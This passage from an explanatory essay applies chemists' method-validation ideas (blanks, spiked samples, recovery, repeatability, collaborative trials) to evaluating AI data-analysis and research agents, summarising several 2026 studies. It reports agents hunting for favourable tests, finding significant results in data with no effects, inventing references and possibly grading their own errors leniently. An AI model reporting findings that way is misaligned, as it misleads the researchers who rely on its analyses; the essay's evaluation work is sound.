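| Close relative of the drug | Data in which another cause produces a similar pattern | The agent names the usual cause |
| Degraded tablet | Conditions under which the usual rule fails | The agent still applies the rule |
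| Orthogonal procedure | A second analysis with different assumptions or measurements | The two analyses disagree |

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tried the first of these in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They gave OpenAI's agent GPT-5.2-Codex 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football players with darker skin get more red cards. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, the team collected 100 answers on the real data and 100 on copies with each column shuffled separately, which destroys all relationships between columns. In both sets, they varied details that should not matter, such as column names.

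They accepted a "yes" only if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and those answers overlapped by less than 20% with the answers on noise. Six of the 11 datasets failed at least one check, but five of those failures matter less because the agent's average answer was below 50. The clearest failure was on whether smaller classes go with better school results. The agent leaned towards yes, with an average of 55.8, but its answers overlapped by 28% with those it gave on noise.

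On the shuffled data the average answer was always between 7 and 32, so the agent usually recognised that there was nothing to find. Sometimes it still gave a strong yes. When the team read these analyses, they found that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect.)

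Shuffling every column is a fairly easy test, more like a reagent blank than a tablet without the drug, because it removes the matrix along with the analyte. In real data, schools with small classes may also have richer parents, and an agent could mistake an effect of income for an effect of class size. A test closer to the drug-free tablet would remove only the effect of class size, for instance by swapping class sizes among schools where parents have similar incomes. The gene-screening company's specificity test has the same problem, because shuffling the labels "diseased" and "healthy" also breaks their link with the freezing delay. An agent could pass that test and still be misled by the delay in the real data. To catch this error, the company could compare two groups of healthy samples frozen after different delays.

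Blanks can also test individual findings. *When AI Does Science* (2025) audited three radiation biology results from Kosmos, the data-analysis agent, and compared the genes in question with random sets of genes. One result was well supported, one was plausible but unproven, and one was false. Random sets are an imperfect blank because using them assumes that genes are interchangeable, but genes in the same pathway tend to vary together.

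### A correct result with the wrong explanation

*Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) describes a case where the source of interference is known. Agents ran a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice and had to find out whether photon arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons. They can, because a muon's light reaches the detector in a sharp early burst, with a larger fraction of its photons arriving within one nanosecond of the first than an electron's.

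In five runs, Claude Opus 4.6 received the question with no hint about what to measure. In three of them it computed the fraction of photons arriving in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own duration. For particles passing 10 metres from the detector, this fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which the agent explained by saying that electrons produce the sharper early burst. In the fixed one-nanosecond window the order is reversed, with 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. The agent's fraction reflected a difference in the number of photons. Electron events contained about eight times as many, so a few late photons lengthened the event and left most of the light in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produce about four photons, the difference disappeared.

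Eulig counted four such cases in 20 runs with this model, including runs with more guidance, and three in eight runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. All five Claude runs whose prompt supplied the right measure and the physics behind it used the measure correctly, while none of the five unguided runs found it.

Eulig proposes a check that resembles the test with degraded tablets. A reviewer uses the agent's explanation to predict what will happen under conditions that the agent did not use to support it, then runs the simulation under those conditions. This check caught four of the seven cases. Recomputing the result with the correct measure caught the other three, but that requires already knowing the correct measure. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so these results don't estimate how many new errors the checks would catch. A wrong explanation can also happen to predict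 the new results correctly. The evidence comes from one simulated task, which one person coded.

Training can make this kind of error more common. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tested models on problems in which changed physical conditions make the standard formula invalid. The standard formula's exact result made up 29.8% of the original model's wrong answers, 74.5% after training that rewarded correct final answers, and 16.1% after a different kind of training, privileged distillation. These are shares of the wrong answers, so they don't show which model was wrong most often, but they suggest that rewarding only final answers can strengthen a model's habit of using the standard formula.

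Most errors in reasoning are less serious than Eulig's examples. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a reasoning error. In 22 of them, the model had repaired the error or abandoned the line of thought containing it, or the error was on a side issue or too small to change the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. Evaluators can measure this problem directly by grading the answer and explanation separately, as *PertReason* (2026) does for predictions of how cells respond when a gene is disturbed. It accepts an explanation if the steps connect and include at least half of the links in a reference explanation. New discoveries have no reference explanation, so they can't be graded this way.

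### When a second analysis helps

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) had two agents analyse the same US health survey data. One agent found that people with more vitamin D in their blood had slightly fewer symptoms of depression (p = 0.0006). The other found no association (p = 0.855).

The instructions explain much of the difference. Fa and Culjak told each agent which conclusion to support, and to try another defensible analysis if the first did not support it. They told the first agent to weight the survey responses and adjust for factors such as income, body mass and smoking. They told the second to skip the weighting and adjust for little beyond age and sex. The experiment therefore shows how easily a user can get a preferred answer from an agent, but not that agents would disagree this much without such instructions.

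The two results are also less contradictory than their p-values suggest. Per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, the first agent estimated a change of −0.045 points on a 27-point depression scale. The second estimated +0.005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.050 to +0.060. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the association the first found. Fa and Culjak could have learned more from a blank, made by shuffling the vitamin D values among similar people, and counted how often the first agent still found what it had been told to find.

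Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from an agent's data analysis should come with serious attempts to refute it, since agents can make such attempts with little effort. They discuss POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests that could falsify a hypothesis and converts each p-value into an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. It then combines the scores. If it multiplies them, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 when there is no effect, however many tests the agent runs before stopping. This limits false positives due to chance, but it does not protect against attributing a real association to the wrong cause. More tests on the same records may all share the same interference, so Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments as well.

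### False findings among a thousand hypotheses

Weak specificity does more harm as agents test more hypotheses. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. If it detects 80% of real effects (80% power), it finds 16 of the true ones. If it gets a false positive for 5% of the other 980, it adds 49 false findings. Only 16 of its 65 findings, or about 25%, are right. This calculation applies the earlier formula for a checker, with p = 0.02, s = 0.8 and f = 0.05.

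The 5% false-positive rate assumes that the agent chose its test in advance. If it runs five independent tests on each hypothesis and keeps the best result, the rate rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, which produces about 222 false findings. Even if the agent detected all 20 real effects, only 8% of its findings would be right.

A second, orthogonal procedure can remove most of the false findings. If it has the same power and false-positive rate as the first but makes its errors independently, it keeps about 13 of the 16 true findings and only two or three of the 49 false ones, so about 84% of the remaining findings are right. But if the same interference causes errors in both procedures, the second may confirm all 49 false findings.

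An agent that relies on published papers may also overestimate how many hypotheses are true. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses reported as successful in the literature minus the share that are true or replicate. In its example, 92% are reported as successful but only 36% hold up, a gap of 56 percentage points. An agent that trusted the published rate would see little need for blanks.

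Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's false-positive rate is below 5% takes at least 59 independent blanks with no false findings, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes at least 598.

Few evaluations include cases with nothing to find. Rewolinski and colleagues observe that most work on data-science agents has measured capability and paid little attention to whether the conclusions can be trusted. Their own study includes such cases, and *When AI Does Science* does too, in the form of random gene sets. Eulig's simulation always contains a real difference between the particles, and Fa and Culjak used only real survey data. The experts who checked Kosmos's statements provided something close to an orthogonal procedure, but the statements all came from reports on real research questions, so we can't tell from their verdicts how many discoveries Kosmos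 would report from a dataset that contains none.

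## Accuracy and range: tests with known answers

The experts who checked Kosmos's statements could judge only what Kosmos had reported, so nobody knows what it overlooked. Finding out would require testing it on data whose contents somebody already knew. Chemists determine accuracy this way, by comparing measured values with accepted reference values. These values are called "accepted" rather than "true" because chemists can learn what a sample contains only by measuring it, and that measurement has an error too.

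### Reference materials, spiking and recovery

The most direct test is to run the procedure on a reference material. The material's producer establishes its purity independently, for instance by measuring water, solvent residues and by-products and subtracting them from 100%. If the certificate gives a purity of 99.6% with an uncertainty of 0.2%, and the procedure finds 98.1%, the procedure reads low. But a pure powder has no matrix, so this test can't show whether some of the drug stays stuck in the fillers. ICH wants laboratories to show accuracy under regular test conditions, with the matrix present and every preparation step included.

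Spiking meets this condition. The analyst adds a known amount of drug to the fillers and takes the mixture through the whole procedure. Some matrices, such as milk, are impossible to recreate without the analyte. The analyst then measures an ordinary sample before and after adding more:

recovery (%) = 100 × (amount found after spiking − amount found before) / amount added

If a laboratory can't obtain the components for a realistic spiked sample, it can compare its results with those of an orthogonal procedure, but it has to report how accurate that procedure is.

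ICH suggests three concentrations with three replicates each. For the 50 mg tablet, the analyst could spike the fillers with 80%, 100% and 120% of the declared content (invented results):

| Drug added | Drug found in three preparations | Mean recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mg | 39.5, 39.7 and 39.3 mg | 98.8% |
| 50 mg | 49.4, 49.8 and 49.3 mg | 99.0% |
| 60 mg | 59.2, 59.5 and 58.9 mg | 98.7% |

The overall mean recovery is 98.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.4% to 99.2%. The interval excludes 100%, so the procedure almost certainly reads a little low, but it lies within the acceptance criterion of 98% to 102%, so the error is too small to matter for this purpose. Testing several levels can reveal errors that cancel out in the overall mean. For example, recoveries of 96%, 99% and 102% at low, middle and high levels would average 99%, which meets the criterion, even though the procedure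 understates weak tablets and overstates strong ones.

### The range and its lower end

The range of a procedure is the interval between the lowest and highest results for which its response, accuracy and precision are all suitable. For an impurity, the lower end matters most. ICH gives two formulas for estimating it:

detection limit = 3.3σ/S

quantitation limit = 10σ/S

Here σ is the standard deviation of the response, which the analyst can estimate by measuring blanks repeatedly. S is the slope of the calibration line, so dividing by it converts scatter in the signal into a concentration.

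Suppose the blank signals have a standard deviation (σ) of 12 area units, and the signal of an impurity rises by 400 area units per µg/mL. The detection limit is 3.3 × 12/400, or about 0.10 µg/mL, and the quantitation limit is 10 × 12/400, or 0.30 µg/mL. The tablet solution contains 500 µg/mL of drug, so these limits correspond to impurity levels of 0.02% and 0.06%. If the company must report impurities at or above 0.1%, the procedure is sensitive enough. The laboratory would still confirm the quantitation limit by testing samples prepared near that concentration.

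ICH does not derive the factor 3.3, but the factor matches a common convention that limits false alarms and misses to 5% each. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a blank's signal exceeds its average by more than 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so the laboratory can report the impurity as present whenever the signal passes that threshold. A sample whose average signal lies on the threshold would fall below it half the time. To be missed only 5% of the time, a sample needs an average signal another 1.645σ higher, 3.29σ above the blank's average. In the example, the laboratory would detect the impurity only half the time at about 0.05 µg/mL, which is half the detection limit.

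### Planting effects in real data

An evaluator can spike a dataset much as a chemist spikes a tablet. To test the gene-screening agent, the company could take only healthy tissue samples and divide them at random into two groups labelled "diseased" and "healthy", so that the groups differ only by chance. The evaluator then picks a gene and multiplies its readings in the "diseased" group by 1.2 to plant a 20% increase. The matrix stays intact, including the correlations between genes and the quirks of the measuring equipment.

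ICH recommends at least five concentrations for checking a calibration line, and five effect sizes seem a sensible minimum here too. The evaluator runs the agent 20 times at each size, with a new gene and a new random split each time, and plots two curves against the planted size. One shows how often the agent reports the gene, and the other how large it says the increase is. The results might look like this (again invented):

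| Planted increase | Runs reporting the gene | Average increase reported | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 of 20 | 19% | 380% |
| 10% | 4 of 20 | 18% | 180% |
| 20% | 11 of 20 | 25% | 125% |
| 40% | 19 of 20 | 41% | 103% |
| 80% | 20 of 20 | 79% | 99% |

Recovery is far too high for the small effects because the agent reports them only when chance has made them look large. The agent's usable range starts between 20% and 40%. Twenty runs are too few to determine precisely where the range starts, since 19 detections out of 20 are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%.

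The design also needs copies of the data with nothing planted, because an agent that reports something every time would detect every effect. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in simulated data without any effects, and the agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. The team also developed a correction. It replays the agent on subsamples of the data and records how often the agent chooses the same analysis again. Let u be the p-value that the agent originally reported, a₁ the rate of choosing the analysis again when its p-value on the subsample is at most u, and a₀ the rate on the other subsamples. The corrected p-value is

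u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

If the agent reports p = 0.03 and chooses the same analysis again in 80% of the favourable subsamples but 40% of the others, the corrected value is 0.058, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. It adjusts the p-value but not the estimated effect size, so it doesn't replace a recovery test. It also works poorly for open-ended prompts, because the agent may rarely choose the same analysis twice.

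The closest published match to a spiking study is a simulation that Rewolinski and colleagues ran to check their tests before applying them to real questions. For each of 11 datasets, they fitted a regression and kept its predictions as the signal. They then added enough random noise that the signal explained 1% or 10% of the variation in the outcome, and made another version with only noise. They ran the agent 25 times per dataset at each level. Its answers moved towards "yes" as the signal grew, except on two datasets where they correctly moved towards "no" because the signal ran against the direction in the question. The agent reported its confidence on the 0-to-100 scale but did not estimate the size of the effect, so recovery can't be calculated. The planted signal also followed a simple linear model, which is probably easier to find than most real effects.

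A real disease changes many genes, and to different degrees in different patients, whereas the planted increase affects one gene uniformly. Chemists face a similar limitation. Drug stirred into powdered filler may dissolve more readily than drug compacted into a tablet, so recovery from a spiked powder can overstate recovery from a tablet.

A planted effect can't be in the model's training data, because the evaluator has only just made it up. But what the model has read can still affect the result. If the literature links other genes to the disease, the agent may dismiss the planted gene and report a familiar one. The evaluator could replace the gene names with codes, as Rewolinski and colleagues did with column names in some runs. But the agent then couldn't look the genes up in the literature, so the test would no longer match normal use.

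### Published results and unpublished problems

Evaluators can also withhold a result that human researchers have found and test whether an agent arrives at it. Such a result is real rather than planted, but the model may have learned it in training. Mitchener and colleagues report three runs in which Kosmos reproduced human findings. Two of these findings were unpublished or appeared after the training cutoff of the language models Kosmos used. The third was already in print, and although Kosmos did not open that paper during the run, the underlying models may have seen it in training.

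In one of the runs, Kosmos analysed unpublished measurements from the brains of cooled mice. Its estimates for 15 metabolites matched the human team's almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), but since both used the same measurements, this mainly shows that Kosmos did the arithmetic correctly. Its agreement with the team's interpretation, that the cold brain recycles the building blocks of DNA and RNA, is more informative. However, that interpretation isn't a certified value. The data cover metabolite levels at one moment, not their rates of change, so they can't fully exclude that the brain made new building blocks instead.

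A published answer may also be only one of several good ones. Sourav, He and colleagues (2026), in *Matter to Mechanism*, extracted 2,645 problems from papers on batteries and other materials and withheld the published solutions. Because a battery fault can have more than one remedy, they scored an agent's proposals mainly on qualities such as coherence and plausibility, not on agreement with the paper. This avoids marking down good alternatives, but without an accepted value to compare against, the score doesn't measure accuracy in the chemist's sense.

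Changing the conditions of a published problem reduces the risk that a model recalls the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested five models on 63 theoretical physics problems whose answers are published results and 43 that alter the theoretical conditions. The models solved 49% to 68% of the published problems and, without access to outside material, 19% to 74% of the altered ones. The top score was higher on the altered problems, so the model that achieved it wasn't merely recalling answers. The bottom score was much lower on the altered problems, which might indicate that a weaker model relied more on memory, although the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

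In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research calculations whose answers were, as far as they knew, not public. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Each agent attempted the set only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. No model solved the remaining problem, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve and involves some wordplay in the prompt.

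Training data can still influence results when the answers are unpublished. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, so the method was often public even though the answer was not. When Chandra and colleagues cut off web access, Astra still solved 46 problems, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without it. Many of the problems require formulas from the literature, which the models had evidently memorised. Some contributors also used AI tools to work out their solutions, which may have leaked answers to the companies that run the tools.

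Familiar papers can also lead an agent to a wrong answer. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two of the weaker models used formulas from a related paper that hold only in five dimensions. On another problem, Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a paper it found online instead of from the prompt. It did not make this mistake without web access.

### When the reference value is wrong

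Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, Astra's answer was right in every such case.

If a chemist's procedure finds 98.9% in a material that the certificate puts at 99.6%, the certificate may be wrong. Chemists therefore weigh a discrepancy against the uncertainty of both values. Answer keys rarely state an uncertainty, but its effect is easy to estimate. Suppose an agent answers a share a of the problems correctly, a share e of the reference answers is wrong, and the agent never happens to match a wrong reference. If the two kinds of error are independent, the agent's score is

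score = a × (1 − e)

An agent that is right 98% of the time would score only about 90% against an answer key in which 8% of the answers are wrong. Further improvement could add at most two points, and most of the agent's apparent errors would be errors in the key. For procedures based on statistical models with many input variables, ICH says that the reference procedure should perform at least as well as the new one. An expert's solution written once and not independently checked may no longer perform as well as the strongest agents.

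*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the problem across six physics benchmarks. In the three that draw on public exercises or problems of similar difficulty, physicists examined 152 questions that the model GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. The model was wrong on four. In the other 148, the question or reference answer was defective, or the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key contained the equivalent expression √6·P/18.

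After correction, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, while the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The physicists had reviewed only questions that the model failed on every attempt in a separate run. If the 86 dropped questions all came from that group, removing them could account for the whole rise. Removal may well be the right correction for defective questions, but nobody checked for the same defects in questions where the model's answer was marked correct. The evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems on the theory of solids and liquids, is stronger because the physicists repaired 29 problems and dropped only one. The score on that benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

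Chandra and colleagues' corrections may have a similar bias. If an expert and Astra made the same mistake, their answers would have matched, and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them. Evaluators could also re-derive a random sample of the matching answers, preferably with experts who have not seen the agent's solution.

### Experts as the reference: the Kosmos audit

For open-ended research, experts often have to establish the reference value after the agent has reported. The 2025 audit of Kosmos was an early attempt to do this one statement at a time. The published percentages imply the following counts, from which the 95% confidence intervals follow:

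| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 102 statements as independent even though all of them came from three reports. Experts in the audit could first answer "unsure", but not as a final verdict. If a statement was badly worded or incomplete, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. For those statements, the audit measured the accuracy of the clarified version, which a reader of the report would not have had.

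Two audits from 2026 covered more systems but tested something different. The overview *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* describes one that accompanied a system called ScientistOne and checked 15 papers from each of five systems. Up to 21% of a system's references were invented, and one system's reported scores held up in only 42% of its papers. ScientistOne itself had no invented references among 337. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) examined whether the available records supported a system's claims. A first pass left 7% of the records undecided for a system called Xcientist, compared with 42% to 59% for the other systems. Reviewers then sought further evidence on 172 of the other systems' undecided records and found support for 113, judged that 34 had departed from the evidence, and could not resolve 25. Counting every undecided record as a false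 claim would therefore have greatly overstated the errors.

Both audits compare claims mainly with sources and with the systems' own files, so neither replaces the independent determinations that Kosmos's experts made.

### Time horizons as a range

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses what an agent can do as a length of task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the duration of a task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that can be written as

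probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time, h the 50% horizon, and k describes how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities of public models relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, so newer models probably have longer horizons.

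An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length. Its horizon therefore corresponds to the impurity level that a laboratory misses half the time, not to the detection limit or the upper end of a chemist's range. Agents' horizons can be much shorter at higher success rates. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points give k ≈ 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 95% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than four minutes. If the curve were equally steep for Opus 4.6, which has the 12-hour horizon, it would reach 80% at about 2 hours 10 minutes and 95% at about 19 minutes.

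These 95% figures are extrapolations. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily, which a chemist would call a nonlinear calibration curve. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

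The time horizon also covers only one of the two errors that a detection limit controls. METR's tasks have clear success criteria, so the test records failures to solve them, but it has no equivalent of a blank. METR's reviewers do look for runs in which the agent obtained the score without doing the task. But admitting defeat and confidently submitting a wrong answer affect the horizon equally, although the second would do far more harm in research.

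Repeating a test also helps less with AI than in chemistry. If noise hides an impurity half the time, a few more injections will usually reveal it. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so rerunning it could change the outcome only on the rest.

The top of the range is hard to measure because few tasks are that long. Cotra notes that the 95% interval around Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that its earlier set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The human times used as reference values also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation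 of the analysis. Similarly, a mislabelled reference material would shift all of a laboratory's results but leave their trend intact.

METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ from those in software by orders of magnitude. The gene-screening company therefore couldn't take its agent's range from METR's figures and would have to measure that range on its own kind of data.

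## Precision: how far repeated analyses agree

An agent that finds planted effects well on average may still give different answers from run to run, and a reader usually sees only one of them. The gene-screening company allowed for this by requiring two runs on the same data to share at least 15 of 20 genes. A chemist would ask under what conditions the two runs are made, because runs on the same afternoon will probably agree better than runs a month apart or runs with different models.

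### Repeatability, intermediate precision and reproducibility

Precision is the agreement among repeated results, and ICH distinguishes three levels of it. Repeatability is precision under the same operating conditions over a short time. Intermediate precision is precision within one laboratory when the day, analyst, equipment or surroundings differ. Reproducibility is precision between laboratories.

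For repeatability, ICH asks for at least nine determinations across the range or at least six at 100% of the test concentration. The nine spiked preparations from the accuracy study could supply the nine. Each determination needs its own sample preparation, so six injections of one solution would count as one determination. Six determinations give only a rough estimate of scatter. If their standard deviation is 0.6 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.4 to 1.5, and ICH wants laboratories to report that interval too. ICH sets no minimum for intermediate precision, where the laboratory decides which variations matter and may change several at once. Companies rarely have to show reproducibility to a regulator, but it matters when several sites will use the procedure or when it is to become a published standard.

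Suppose four laboratories each analyse three portions of the same powdered tablets (invented results, in percent of the declared content):

| Laboratory | Results | Mean | Variance within the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.4, 97.8, 99.0 | 98.4 | 0.36 |
| B | 100.4, 101.2, 100.2 | 100.6 | 0.28 |
| C | 97.2, 95.8, 96.8 | 96.6 | 0.52 |
| D | 99.2, 98.2, 99.0 | 98.8 | 0.28 |

The last column averages 0.36, which is the variance within laboratories. The four means have a variance of 2.69, but the scatter of individual results accounts for 0.36/3 = 0.12 of that. The remaining 2.57 is the variance between laboratories.

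| Component | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within laboratories | 0.36 | 0.60 | 12% |
| Between laboratories | 2.57 | 1.60 | 88% |
| Total | 2.93 | 1.71 | 100% |

A customer of laboratory C sees three results within 1.4 points of each other and may conclude that the tablets contain about 96.6% of the declared amount, give or take half a point, but the other laboratories' results differ. More analyses at C would hardly help, because averaging a hundred results from a single laboratory only lowers the standard deviation from 1.71, for one result, to 1.60. Averaging one result from each of the four laboratories lowers it to 0.86. With results from several days, each laboratory could split its own variance in the same way to see how much comes from the change of day.

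### Collaborative trials and the Horwitz function

Chemists measure reproducibility in collaborative trials. The organiser sends portions of the same materials to a group of laboratories, usually at least eight, and all of them follow the same written procedure. In 1980 William Horwitz, a chemist at the FDA, and two colleagues described a pattern in the results of such trials. The relative standard deviation between laboratories (RSD, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) depended mainly on how concentrated the analyte was, and surprisingly little on what it was or how the laboratories measured it:

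RSD (%) = 2^(1 − 0.5 log₁₀ C)

C is the analyte's share of the sample by mass. For a pure substance, C is 1 and the expected RSD is 2%. The expected RSD doubles each time C falls a hundredfold, so it is 4% when the analyte makes up 1% of the sample and 16% at one part per million.

The function is empirical, with no agreed theory behind it. It has roughly held over thousands of trials, though at very low concentrations laboratories tend to do better than it predicts. In practice, it is used to judge whether the spread between laboratories is reasonable. If the tablets in the example weigh 200 mg, the drug makes up a quarter of the sample and the function predicts an RSD of about 2.5%. The four laboratories had 1.7%, or 0.7 times the prediction. Organisers become suspicious of a procedure when this ratio is above 2. They also ask questions when it is far below 0.5, because the laboratories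 may have discussed their results before reporting them.

AI research has no comparable record, so when two agents disagree about a dataset, nobody can look up how much disagreement is normal for a question of that difficulty. It also isn't clear what would replace concentration in the formula.

### The same levels for research agents

| Level | In the laboratory | For a research agent |
|---|---|---|
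| Repeatability | Same analyst and instrument, short interval | Same agent, model, prompt and data, run again |
| Intermediate precision | Another day, analyst or instrument | Another day, a reworded prompt or a different scaffold |
| Reproducibility | Other laboratories | Other models, and agents built by other teams |

The scaffold is the program around the model that controls the model's input and which tools it can use. Computer scientists often use "reproducibility" to mean running the same code on the same data again, which the table does not include. The equivalent in chemistry would be recalculating a result from a stored chromatogram.

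Rerunning an AI agent can change the result far more than rerunning the program it delivers. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and asked them to improve it. They scored each delivered program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, using a million flights the agents never saw. They tested three agents on each of two models, running each of the six pairings 52 times with the same prompt, data and budget. Rerunning a delivered program changed its score by about 0.0002. Rerunning the agent gave a standard deviation of 0.0107 for the median pairing, about fifty times as much.

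That was also more than the spread between the six pairings' average scores, which was 0.0095. A comparison based on three runs of each put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. For a conventional test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of runs needed per agent is roughly

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference between the agents. A difference of half a standard deviation takes 64 runs of each. For the differences between agents that they observed, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka put the number at 39 to 113. The result comes from one task, and the companies hosting the models may have changed something behind the scenes during the two days of testing, so the conditions were slightly less constant than strict repeatability requires. Anyone who rents a model has the same problem.

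### Two studies of repeated data analysis

Research agents report conclusions as well as scores, and two studies from February and March 2026 examined how the conclusions vary. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) used 3,718 records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to combine twelve yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year, and test whether the rate depends on the number of appointments. The study tested two models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and gave the instructions either all at once or in five steps. It also varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable next word, using settings of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 (GPT-5-mini runs only at 1.0). The study ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

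Results differed between identical runs even at temperature 0, where a model should in principle always pick the most probable word. The estimated slopes varied in size and sign and fell into clusters. Most of the differences came from how the models prepared the data, for instance how they treated missing values. The standard deviation, a chemist's usual measure of precision, describes such clusters poorly because it is suited to a single smooth scatter.

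The conclusions varied less between runs than the slopes did. Most runs found no statistically significant relationship, as the human analyst had, and only a small number of the single-prompt runs produced a result that could be mistaken for a significant one. A slightly positive slope and a slightly negative one don't contradict each other if neither can be distinguished from zero. The models wrote their code in a single attempt, without seeing its output, so an agent that can inspect and correct its work might vary less.

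Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents more freedom. Their agents explored the data and revised their own code, and differed only in the model (two from Anthropic, two from Alibaba's Qwen family) and in the instructions. For each of three datasets the team fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate:

- whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin
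- whether AI assistance lengthens programming tasks, in data from a randomised trial by METR
- whether Americans who watch more television news hold political positions that fit their stated ideology more closely

Five personas, or sets of instructions, ranged from one that described the hypothesis as probably false to one that instructed the agent to maximise the evidence for it by any means. A language-model auditor judged 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%) methodologically acceptable.

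On the television question, acceptable runs produced estimates on both sides of zero. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was higher with the most determined persona than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. Two runs, one from each persona, would therefore reach opposite verdicts at least 34% of the time on the television data and at least 66% on the programming data. For comparison, when 29 human teams analysed the red-card data, 20 found a significant effect and nine did not, so 44% of all possible pairs of teams disagreed.

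The large shifts came from the two personas that instructed the agent to search for supportive analyses. Agents that were only told the hypothesis was plausible or implausible differed modestly. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs from those two personas, compared with 21% to 23% for the other three, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The choice of model also shifted the results. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts and had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%. Its analyses may have been better, or it may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

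In a collaborative trial, all laboratories follow one procedure. These agents chose their own, as laboratories do in a proficiency test, where chemists expect more disagreement. In a part of the study closer to a collaborative trial, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one of the human teams that had analysed the red cards, and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The new estimates clustered around that team's original result. This suggests that much of the spread comes from choices the question leaves open, though the evidence is from a single specification on a well-known dataset. Robustness testing examines which choices matter most.

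### How often benchmarks report repeated runs

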